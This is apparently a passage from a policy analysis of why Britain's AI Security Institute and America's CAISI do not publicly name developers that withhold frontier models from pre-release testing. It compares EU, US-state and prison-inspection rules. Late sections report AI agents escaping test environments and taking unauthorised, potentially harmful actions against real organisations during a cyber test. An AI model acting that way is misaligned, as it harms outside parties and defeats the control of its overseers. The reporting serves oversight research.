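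Gemini 4 Argon was also a poor example if Narayan wanted to show that the problem was over, because Google makes it and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. Google had limited the model to vetted cyber security experts, so AISI may well have been testing it ahead of a wider release. But Narayan's remark did not indicate whether Anthropic or OpenAI had resumed sharing. It did show how flexible the January rule had become, since he had earlier declined to comment on models being tested and was now naming one while AISI was testing it.

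When Bloomberg pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. This was a prediction about future access, and it leaves open what access AISI had at the time.

Byrne's committee, now renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finally questioned AISI on 13 October. The agenda for the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists de Zoete on a panel with two senior officials, right after representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. MPs asked the companies how they work with AISI, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government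 "has still not decided how or when it will act". In November the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's protections.

No public statement appears to confirm that AISI has tested Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, before or after release. Anthropic has since widened access to at least one Mythos model abroad. In November, The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported that an Indian government agency had received a Mythos model, but did not specify the version. The EU's cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 in September and did not have 5.1 either. AISI may have quietly received both models in October, in which case access was delayed. It may also have decided to spend its time on newer models.

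Access was still voluntary at the end of November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a news release from the Prime Minister's Office dated 30 November, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. At his request, AISI also published a letter about the growing risks of AI. In it, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI can evidently make alarming statements about the industry as a whole when ministers want them published.

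### Who would be named when an ally blocks access

If Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because the White House asked it to, naming Anthropic alone would have been misleading. The company could reply that it had done what its own government wanted and had let American organisations examine the model. It could also fairly argue that it had broken no testing pledge, since neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul commitments clearly required it to give AISI access to a model.

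An accurate statement would have had to mention the White House, which would have been much more serious for Britain than naming only a company. A government that names a company loses some goodwill with that company, but accusing the US administration of obstructing British safety tests would have risked AISI's access to every American developer at once, while Narayan was trying to get that access restored. Burnham met President Trump at the UN on 22 September, two days before Politico published its story. Whether they discussed AISI is not public, but starting a public dispute that week would have been awkward.

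Publicly naming the developer would also have been less likely to work in this case. Naming puts pressure on a developer because customers, investors and staff may care that it broke a promise, but they could do little about a White House policy. Some American voters might approve of the policy. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, argued on X that Britain might get earlier access to US software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Any pressure on Anthropic would have been to defy the government that had shut off its models in June.

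The outcome gives some support to the quiet approach. Seventeen days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the request was no longer in place and credited Narayan's lobbying. But the request was public throughout that period, because journalists had exposed it, a British official had confirmed it anonymously, and the press had reported the administration's reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the lobbying or the embarrassing publicity mattered, or whether the request ended because American officials had finished their own tests.

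AISI also had a less risky option than an accusation, which was to state on 1 September only that it had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch. Customers would then have known about the gap in access, though not the reason for it. De Zoete's letter came close to such a statement, and there is no sign that it damaged relations with Anthropic or Washington. That is weak evidence about whether an earlier statement would have damaged them, since he was only repeating what the company had said.

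Commentators disagreed about what Britain should learn. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the report "just the start of what is to come", arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If McBride is right, a British law would only partly solve the problem, because Anthropic would face a legal demand from Britain and a request, or perhaps an export ban, from the United States, and would probably obey the United States, where it is based. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more worried about safety than about Britain's position. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so relying on American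 testers alone would mean losing the stronger of the two.

### Whether Mythos 5.1 was the first model withheld

According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model kept from AISI before launch. ITPro made the narrower claim that AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, likewise described the omission as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

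The broad claim conflicts with Google's own account that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro, a major model, only after its release. The claim holds only if "kept from" means deliberately excluding AISI, not giving it the model late. Nobody has established that Google deliberately excluded AISI, but there is also no published evidence that AISI asked for Mythos 5.1 and was refused.

The Gemini case does not contradict the narrow claim, but Politico's report of April 2024, a month after the launch of Claude 3, may. Politico reported that Anthropic had not yet given AISI any unreleased model. If that was right, AISI did not have Claude 3 before its launch, and Mythos 5.1 was at least the second important Anthropic model released without early tests by AISI. If Politico was wrong or out of date, the narrow claim may be true. AISI has since published early tests of several Anthropic models, but not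 of every one, so even a consistent record of early testing from late 2024 onwards would be partly an assumption.

Official statements do not establish whether Mythos 5.1 was the first model AISI had missed. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. Engagement could mean anything from a phone call to full access, and the minister did not claim that AISI had received every model. In June the House of Lords was told about two specific successes. De Zoete did not address the question in the quoted parts of his letter. MPs asked in 2024 and 2026 for the list that would answer it, and the government declined to publish it both times.

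## Where the law compels access or a written rule says when to name

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and neither appears to have published a rule on when it would name a developer that refused. Other bodies have firmer arrangements. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to AI models and fine developers that refuse. American states have started requiring developers to disclose how outsiders test their models. Two organisations that visit prisons have written rules on when they may break their usual confidentiality.

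None of these arrangements guarantees that the public hears about a refusal. But EU officials have spoken more freely than British ones about a model they lacked access to, and they began before they had any power to demand it.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work of exercising them. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

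Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may ask for access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or through deeper technical means, including source code. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which leaves room for negotiation before any demand for access.

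The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can request. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests.

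Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to give access up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

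It is less clear that the Commission can get access to a model before release, which is when AISI wants it. Stan wrote that it could, but a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption exempts testing entirely, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

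It is similarly unclear whether the Act applies to models that a developer keeps out of Europe, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and could argue that the model was not on the EU market.

### What the Commission must publish

Neither these three articles nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce that it has asked for access to a model, that a developer has refused or what an evaluation found. Even when the Commission fines a developer, Article 101 requires it only to inform the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, "as appropriate". By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its decisions to fine a platform, including the company's name.

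The AI Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Under the implementing regulation, however, the Commission can release material that a company calls confidential if it disagrees with the label or finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object, after which the Commission can still release the material. A developer would struggle to present the bare fact that it refused access as a trade secret, so the Commission could probably publish that fact if it wanted to.

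In April, Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) objected that the draft did not provide for publishing results or reporting on the status of cases. Written for the Future of Life Institute, it recommended that the Commission publish a redacted summary after each evaluation. The final regulation, adopted three months later, does not require this.

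### What EU officials said while they lacked Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, four months before the Commission's powers took effect. European regulators did not have the model, and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, discussed this openly.

On 7 May he told reporters that Anthropic had to be transparent and give the Commission assurances about the risks, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). He added that access itself was not the issue, because the EU had laws for dealing with such risks.

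Four days later Regnier compared OpenAI and Anthropic by name. He said OpenAI had proactively offered access to its models, while talks with Anthropic were good but not far enough along for him to speculate about access. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reports that he said the two sets of talks were at different levels. OpenAI confirmed the same day that European partners would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model for security work.

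The comparison put some pressure on Anthropic, but Regnier did not accuse it of refusing anything. According to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*, he said the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access in concrete terms.

Members of the European Parliament added to the pressure in May, when 30 of them from six political groups asked that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, get access to the new generation of models. The Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice (Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* describes both steps).

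Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* quotes Regnier on 1 June welcoming progress on "potential future access". The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and American export controls complicated the talks. The Commission also criticised those controls, in a warning quoted in the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). British ministers made no comparable public complaint when the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI that autumn.

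On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and "is testing it now". The Next Web reported that testing began that day, but his statement gave no start date. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), so ENISA received it too late for a pre-deployment test. Clubic reported that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, so neither company gave the agency early access.

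Regnier also confirmed that ENISA would not have Mythos 5.1, the newest version. In the same article, an unnamed person familiar with the matter said that AISI lacked the model. The Commission therefore acknowledged on the record, within ten days of the launch, the kind of gap in access that the British Cabinet Office would neither confirm nor deny that week. Regnier did not say that ENISA had asked for Mythos 5.1 or that Anthropic had refused, so his statement fell short of fully naming Anthropic for denying access.

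### Whether legal power made the Commission more open

The timing suggests that it did not. Regnier made his most pointed comparison in May, when the Commission could not yet demand anything. The prospect of enforcement may have made him more confident, since the Commission was already indicating that it could require access from August if necessary. He also had less to lose than AISI, because Anthropic had given EU bodies no access to Mythos and so could not retaliate by withdrawing it.

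ENISA's access is weak evidence of what the law can achieve. The Commission credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and there is no public sign that it issued a formal demand under Article 92. Clubic notes that the Commission did not say whether political pressure had led to the deal. Anthropic had agreed in principle before the powers took effect but handed over the model only afterwards. The law may have helped finish the negotiation, but the easing of American restrictions may have mattered more.

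When the Commission started using its powers, it was at first less open about companies than Regnier had been. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests but did not say which companies had received them. She did not name them in a speech in Dublin on 14 October either. Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to Constantin, who had not verified the report.

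Virkkunen herself named OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 November, when she told four journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies further questions about incidents in which their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments. She acknowledged in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although developers are legally required to report them.

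The August requests covered outside testing. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that every company had replied, and that European law requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. This slightly overstates the Act, whose Article 55 requires developers to evaluate such models but does not specify that outsiders must do it. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, goes further on outside testing, but even the code does not entitle a particular government institute to a model. If the companies told the Commission that they had turned down requests from AISI or CAISI, the Commission has not published that information.

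### Disclosure duties in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to inform the public. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

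A developer could comply with SB 53 without mentioning AISI. The developer would report any testing by a private firm, and if nobody outside the company had tested the model, the report should make that clear. But SB 53 does not require the developer to disclose which institutes requested the model and failed to get it, or when each tester received it. The developer may also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

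SB 53 would still have changed the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. The law counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could hardly have argued that the "experimental" label exempted a model open to all of its free users. It would have had to report on outside testing by launch day, so readers would have learned in March 2025 whether outside evaluators had taken part, though perhaps not that AISI still had no access to the model.

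SB 53 can also turn a testing pledge into a legal duty, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised in its framework to give AISI every new model would take a legal risk by withholding one. It could change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company will avoid the problem by not naming any institute in its framework.

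New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, and it has much the same gap. A developer must describe the role outside evaluators played but need not list those it turned away.

Audits, which Illinois addresses in SB 315, could in principle reveal more, because an auditor can read a company's correspondence. But an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework would treat refusing access as a failure only if the framework had promised it. Even then, the public would learn of the refusal only if the published part of the audit included that finding.

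### Inspectors who may break confidentiality

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a Committee for the Prevention of Torture, which visits prisons, police stations and other places of detention. States that join its convention must let the committee in and let it interview detainees in private. In return, the committee keeps its findings confidential unless the state agrees to publication.

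Article 10(2) of the convention makes an exception, allowing the committee to issue a public statement if a state "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation" after the committee's recommendations. Two-thirds of the committee's members must agree, and the state must first have a chance to give its views.

The committee did this in July 2001 over Russia's conduct in Chechnya. It criticised Russia for failing to hold a thorough and independent inquiry into events at a detention facility in Chernokozovo, and for doing too little to uncover and prosecute other cases of ill-treatment. It issued further statements about Chechnya in 2003 and 2007, so the first evidently did not solve the problem.

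The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also works in confidence, visiting prisoners and raising abuses privately with the authorities. In 2005 it published its policy on when it may condemn a government or armed group in public. All four of these conditions must hold:

- The violations are major, and are repeated or likely to be repeated.
- ICRC staff have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them.
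- Confidential approaches have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected.

In June 2007 the ICRC used this policy against the government of Myanmar, which it accused of major and repeated violations, including making prisoners carry supplies for the army. It had stopped its prison visits there in late 2005, when the authorities would not let it work on its usual terms, and the visits did not resume until 2013. The case shows that publicity may not win back access, but it is not evidence that publicity leads to an inspector losing access, because the ICRC went public after its visits had stopped.

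The same policy includes a milder step that would suit a testing institute better. The ICRC may say publicly that it is dissatisfied with the quality of its confidential dialogue, without disclosing what it has found. A similar rule could let an AISI say that talks with a developer about a particular model had failed, after the developer had a chance to respond. The response would help show whether the developer had refused access, the institute had asked late, or the American government had objected.

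The comparison with AI testing is limited because the anti-torture committee has a treaty right to enter prisons, so a state that keeps it out is breaking the law. A developer that declines to give AISI access to a model is at most breaking a vague promise. A state must also give twelve months' notice to leave the convention, while a company can stop cooperating with AISI without notice.

The ICRC is closer to AISI because it often depends on a government's consent. But it reserves public condemnation for grave harm to people, and a withheld model may have harmed nobody. Both organisations are also independent of the governments they criticise, whereas AISI is part of the British government. A written rule would not remove the diplomatic consequences of a statement about an American company.

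### What became of AISI's statutory footing

The British government's January 2025 response did not answer the 2024 request for names, but it promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and consult on binding requirements for the most powerful developers. Ministers became vaguer about both promises over the following year.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Her reply was headed *AI Security Institute* but did not mention AISI. Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer in October, when asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Under the same heading, she described AISI's research and said the government was committed to preparing the country for the changes AI would bring.

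Regulation at the point of use is a poor substitute for early access, because a financial or medical regulator can examine how a bank or hospital uses a chatbot only after the developer has released the model. Both ministers applied the principle to "most" AI systems, which left room to treat the few most powerful ones differently, but neither said how.

In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that AISI's role was to build evidence about the risks and work "in close collaboration" with companies. He did not commit the government to any requirement.

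At the end of November 2026, almost two years after the promise, AISI still had no statutory power to demand a model.

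## Why the institutes stay silent, with each explanation tested against the cases

In each of the five known or reported cases from 2024 to 2026, the public first heard from a newspaper or the developer, not from either institute. In one case, this was about five months after the model's release.

| Case | Who withheld or delayed access | Who disclosed it | Time from release to disclosure | What the institute said |
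|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models, April 2024 | Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reportedly not yet given AISI access | Politico | More than a month for Claude 3; other models were still in development | Nothing known about individual companies; ministers cited commercial sensitivity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google gave AISI the model after release | Google, to TIME | 157 days | Apparently nothing |
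| Meta's models, June 2026 | Meta had not signed an agreement with CAISI; no refused request is known | New York Times, citing four unnamed people; Meta partly confirmed it | Not applicable | A Commerce Department spokesman said CAISI regularly discussed agreements with companies |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, possibly because the White House asked | Financial Times, citing unnamed people | About eight days | AISI's director told MPs that no organisation outside the US had the model |
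| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | The White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models; whether AISI lacked these three is not established | Politico, citing two unnamed sources | Two days | AISI said it was working closely with the US and the developers |

British officials have said more when journalists did not name them. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, cites a British government source who said AISI had definitely not tested Mythos 5.1. The source added that officials feared AISI would stop receiving the most advanced models. Some people in government evidently wanted the public to know, which does not explain why the institute would not say so officially.

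Officials have publicly cited commercial confidentiality and national security as reasons for not discussing access. The other explanations are fear of losing access, AISI's role as the developers' security partner, diplomacy with the United States, and pledges too vague to declare broken. These are inferred from the record, and no official appears to have offered any of them.

### Fear of losing access

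An institute that embarrasses a developer may not receive that developer's next model. A calculation shows when that risk would make silence worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has published estimates.

Suppose an institute tests every model a developer releases, and let V be the value of testing one release. Later releases count for less, partly because the arrangement may end for some other reason. Each one has a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, relative to the one before. The next release is then worth δV, the one after it δ²V, and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). If naming the developer has a chance q of ending its cooperation for good, naming pays only if its benefit B is greater than the expected loss:

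B > qδV/(1−δ)

With V = 1 and δ = 0.8, future access is worth 0.8/0.2, or four releases' worth of testing. If q = 0.3, the expected loss from naming the developer is 1.2 releases' worth. To speak out, the institute would have to value a public statement more than a complete test of a new model. A statement can warn customers and embarrass the developer, but the institute still doesn't have the model.

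The result depends heavily on how long officials expect access to last. If δ is 0.9, the loss rises to 2.7, and if δ is 0.5, it falls to 0.3. Narayan conceded in October 2026 that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot be sure any arrangement will last. If he meant that Washington could cut off access whatever AISI did, then staying silent does less to protect that access than it once did.

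Naming could also deter developers from withholding models, which the basic calculation leaves out. Suppose a developer hands over only 70% of its releases, so its future cooperation is worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8. If naming has a 30% chance of ending that cooperation but otherwise makes the developer hand over everything, the expected value is still 2.8, so naming does not reduce expected access. An institute that believed in deterrence would therefore name repeat offenders and forgive a first lapse. It would also publish this rule in advance, because a penalty deters developers only if they expect it. Neither institute appears to have published such a rule, which suggests that officials do not expect much deterrence or have not planned for it.

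Other developers may react too. If four of them are equally valuable to the institute and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing after seeing a rival named, the expected loss rises by 0.8 to 2.0. They might instead become more cooperative to avoid being named themselves. If withdrawal is the main risk, an institute should become more cautious as more developers cooperate. AISI should then have been most willing to name companies in April 2024, when Google DeepMind was reportedly the only one that had let it test a model early. It named nobody, though it was probably still negotiating with the others.

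An institute that has permanently lost access has none left to lose by naming the developer. If it still hopes to regain access, naming the developer may reduce its chances. A fall of 30 percentage points in those chances would mean losing 1.2 releases' worth of testing, as in the original example. By this calculation, institutes would stay silent during negotiations and be more open if the negotiations fail. The Red Cross followed this pattern in Myanmar, which it condemned publicly after its prison visits had already stopped.

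Several of the AI cases fit this explanation. Ministers were negotiating with Washington and the developers in September 2026 and accused nobody. Meta said it hoped to sign an agreement with CAISI soon, so the Commerce Department had a reason not to embarrass it. Some evidence also suggests that the British government was worried about access before Mythos 5.1 came out. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest AI models.

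The Gemini 2.5 Pro case fits less well. After Google told TIME that AISI got the model late, AISI could have confirmed it at almost no risk, but it apparently said nothing. The European Commission case also fits poorly. In May 2026, while the Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, its spokesman publicly contrasted Anthropic with the more forthcoming OpenAI.

There is also no public evidence that a developer has threatened to withdraw from testing if an institute names it. Officials may still fear this, but q could be much lower than 0.3.

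### Commercial confidentiality and national security

Officials have cited commercial confidentiality for longer than any other reason. Michelle Donelan cited it in April 2024, the new government repeated it in January 2025, and Narayan cited it alongside security in January 2026. This explanation fits the models that were still in development in April 2024, but not Claude 3, which was already on sale.

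Ministers also apply the principle of confidentiality selectively, disclosing cases in which AISI got access that a consistent duty would have kept private. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government sent British companies an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). The letter named Anthropic and the model, which was not publicly available, and reported AISI's finding about its cyber-attack capabilities. Ministers or officials later named Mythos 5, Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon as models AISI had received or was testing.

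The record would better fit a narrower rule, that AISI and ministers disclose only what the developer accepts or has already made public. Developers have little reason to agree to a statement that they withheld a model. Henry de Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 fits this rule, because he cited Anthropic's own announcement as the source for the missing access. However, no published document sets out such a rule, and AISI stayed silent about Gemini 2.5 Pro even after Google spoke, which the rule would not require.

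Officials later cited security as a reason. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a wider process of "securitisation", in which officials present an issue as so threatening that a small circle should settle it outside ordinary public debate. The commentary gives the renaming of AISI and CAISI as examples, and argues that governments and companies increasingly treat access to AI models as a security matter. It covers who gets access and does not discuss the institutes' silence about refusals. Still, it may help explain why Narayan could cite security in 2026 as a reason to withhold information that Donelan had withheld only on commercial grounds.

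The security explanation fits Mythos 5.1 best, because of its cyber capabilities, and fits Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly, because anyone could use it. The April 2026 letter to businesses also shows that the government will publish a finding about a model's ability to attack computers when it thinks a warning will help.

### AISI as the developers' security partner

Besides testing finished models, the AI Security Institute helps leading developers make their systems more secure. It described this as one of two purposes of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, along with improving governments' understanding of AI's risks. Its experts look for weaknesses, and the companies fix them. Companies are more likely to share details of their safeguards with a partner they trust than with one that might criticise them publicly.

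The British government also has other business with these companies. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, notes that the government's memorandum with Anthropic also covers support for Britain's start-ups and universities. In July 2025, Anthropic and Amazon joined a project on safeguarding AI development led by the AI Security Institute. The institute has also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. If naming a developer put any of this work at risk, V in the calculation would exceed the value of testing one model.

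RUSI argues that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. If so, AISI has an advantage in remaining a partner, which it might lose by publicly accusing companies of breaking promises. This is an inference, as RUSI does not discuss AISI in that passage.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) praised the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, but AISI needs developers' permission to examine their models, so it has more reason to stay on good terms with them than the inspectors had with mill owners.

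This partnership may have contributed to the silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1. It cannot be the main reason for the silence in April 2024, when AISI was five months old and most of these arrangements did not exist. It also explains little of CAISI's reticence over Meta, which had not yet signed an agreement. Partnership does not prevent all criticism either, as AISI showed in August 2026.

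### Diplomacy with the United States

Diplomacy is a convincing explanation for the British government's caution in September 2026. According to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Andy Burnham spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI for a leading role in AI safety. When the White House request became public, British officials played down its effect and said the two countries were working closely together. An official complaint that Washington had shut AISI out would have undermined Burnham's case and risked a quarrel with President Trump.

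The government may also not have known at first whom to blame. Minval Politika reports that some British officials suspected a request from Washington but had no confirmation. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg story, says Anthropic did not tell AISI why it had withheld Mythos 5.1. A cautious official could therefore have confirmed that AISI lacked the model, but could not have said with confidence who was responsible.

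The US government had already shown that it could cut off access abruptly when it banned foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in allied countries and foreign employees of American companies. The Commerce Department lifted it less than three weeks later. On its face, the ban also applied to AISI's British staff, but it is not public whether they lost access. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July.

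That episode gave ministers reason to think a dispute might pass quickly, and so to wait. The White House did reportedly drop its September request within weeks. But the European Commission also wanted American models and still criticised the June ban publicly, so dependence on the United States does not always keep officials quiet.

Diplomacy with Washington is a much weaker explanation for the earlier British cases. The April 2024 reports concerned companies and did not mention White House pressure. The US government is not known to have told Google to delay Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google disclosed the delay itself. This explanation does not apply to CAISI, which is part of the US government. Its officials may have domestic political reasons to avoid a dispute with Meta, but nobody has published evidence of any such reasons.

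### Pledges too vague to declare broken

If AISI accused a developer of breaking its testing pledge, the company could reply that neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul commitments clearly required it to give any particular institute early access.

The terms for access are also vague. RUSI notes that developers and outside testers have not agreed what counts as "sufficient" or "adequate" access, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. An institute that received a model for four days, or only with its safeguards on, would therefore find it hard to prove that the developer had given it too little access.

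Of the explanations that officials have not given, this one covers the most cases. It explains why no institute accused a developer in any of the five cases in the table, but not why the institutes didn't state the facts. AISI could say "we received this model three weeks after release" without deciding whether anyone broke a promise. De Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 came close to such a statement.

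Vague pledges also suit both developers and governments. A developer can refuse access without clearly breaking its pledge, and a minister can answer questions about compliance without assessing it, as Feryal Clark did in July 2025. If the wording were officials' main concern, they could have negotiated a clearer text after 2024 or published the access agreements they already had.

### Why AISI names models in its results

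In August 2026 AISI published findings that were embarrassing for two of its most important partners. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that AISI tested seven models on a cyber security task in July. In some runs, models went beyond the limits of the test and took unauthorised, potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

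AISI named both models in a report that any customer or competitor could read, and it also published detailed security information. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that it stays silent to avoid upsetting developers. Neither a general fear of commercial harm nor a general rule of secrecy can therefore explain why it won't say when it received a model.

But AISI had reasons to publish these findings that would not apply if a developer refused it access. The actions had affected people outside the test, and AISI had declared a security incident on its own systems. AISI would have struggled to defend its silence if someone else had found out. The findings also concerned AISI's own conduct. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) says AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards,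 and that misconfigured instructions had contributed in some runs.

It was also easier for AISI to prove what had happened, because it had records of each run, while a claim about refused access might depend on emails, phone calls and different views of what each side had agreed. AISI described what the models did in unusual conditions and did not accuse either company of breaking a promise. Both companies published their own accounts, and Anthropic said it was working closely with AISI to investigate. It is not public whether AISI needed the companies' permission to name them.

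AISI may also stay silent because announcing that a developer withheld a model would remind everyone that it cannot compel access. Ministers promoting AISI abroad have an obvious interest in publicising its striking results instead, since these demonstrate that governments need an institute like it. No document shows that this interest affected a decision, but it fits the Cabinet Office's response to questions about Mythos 5.1, which pointed to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra.

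The developers' later actions are a rough test of whether institutes stay silent for fear of losing access. OpenAI let AISI test Astra before its release in early September, about a month after AISI published the findings. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. There is no evidence that this was retaliation. Anthropic had responded cooperatively in August, and it also withheld the model from everyone else outside the United States, possibly because the White House had asked. OpenAI's continued cooperation suggests that a developer can tolerate bad publicity about a model, but it might react differently if a government accused its executives of going back on their word.

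### Former officials at Anthropic

Two people who helped create Britain's voluntary testing system later took jobs at Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who announced the Bletchley agreement as Prime Minister, became a paid part-time adviser. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit and told MPs about the access negotiations, took a global lobbying role in 2026. These moves make it fair to ask whether officials go easy on companies that might employ them.

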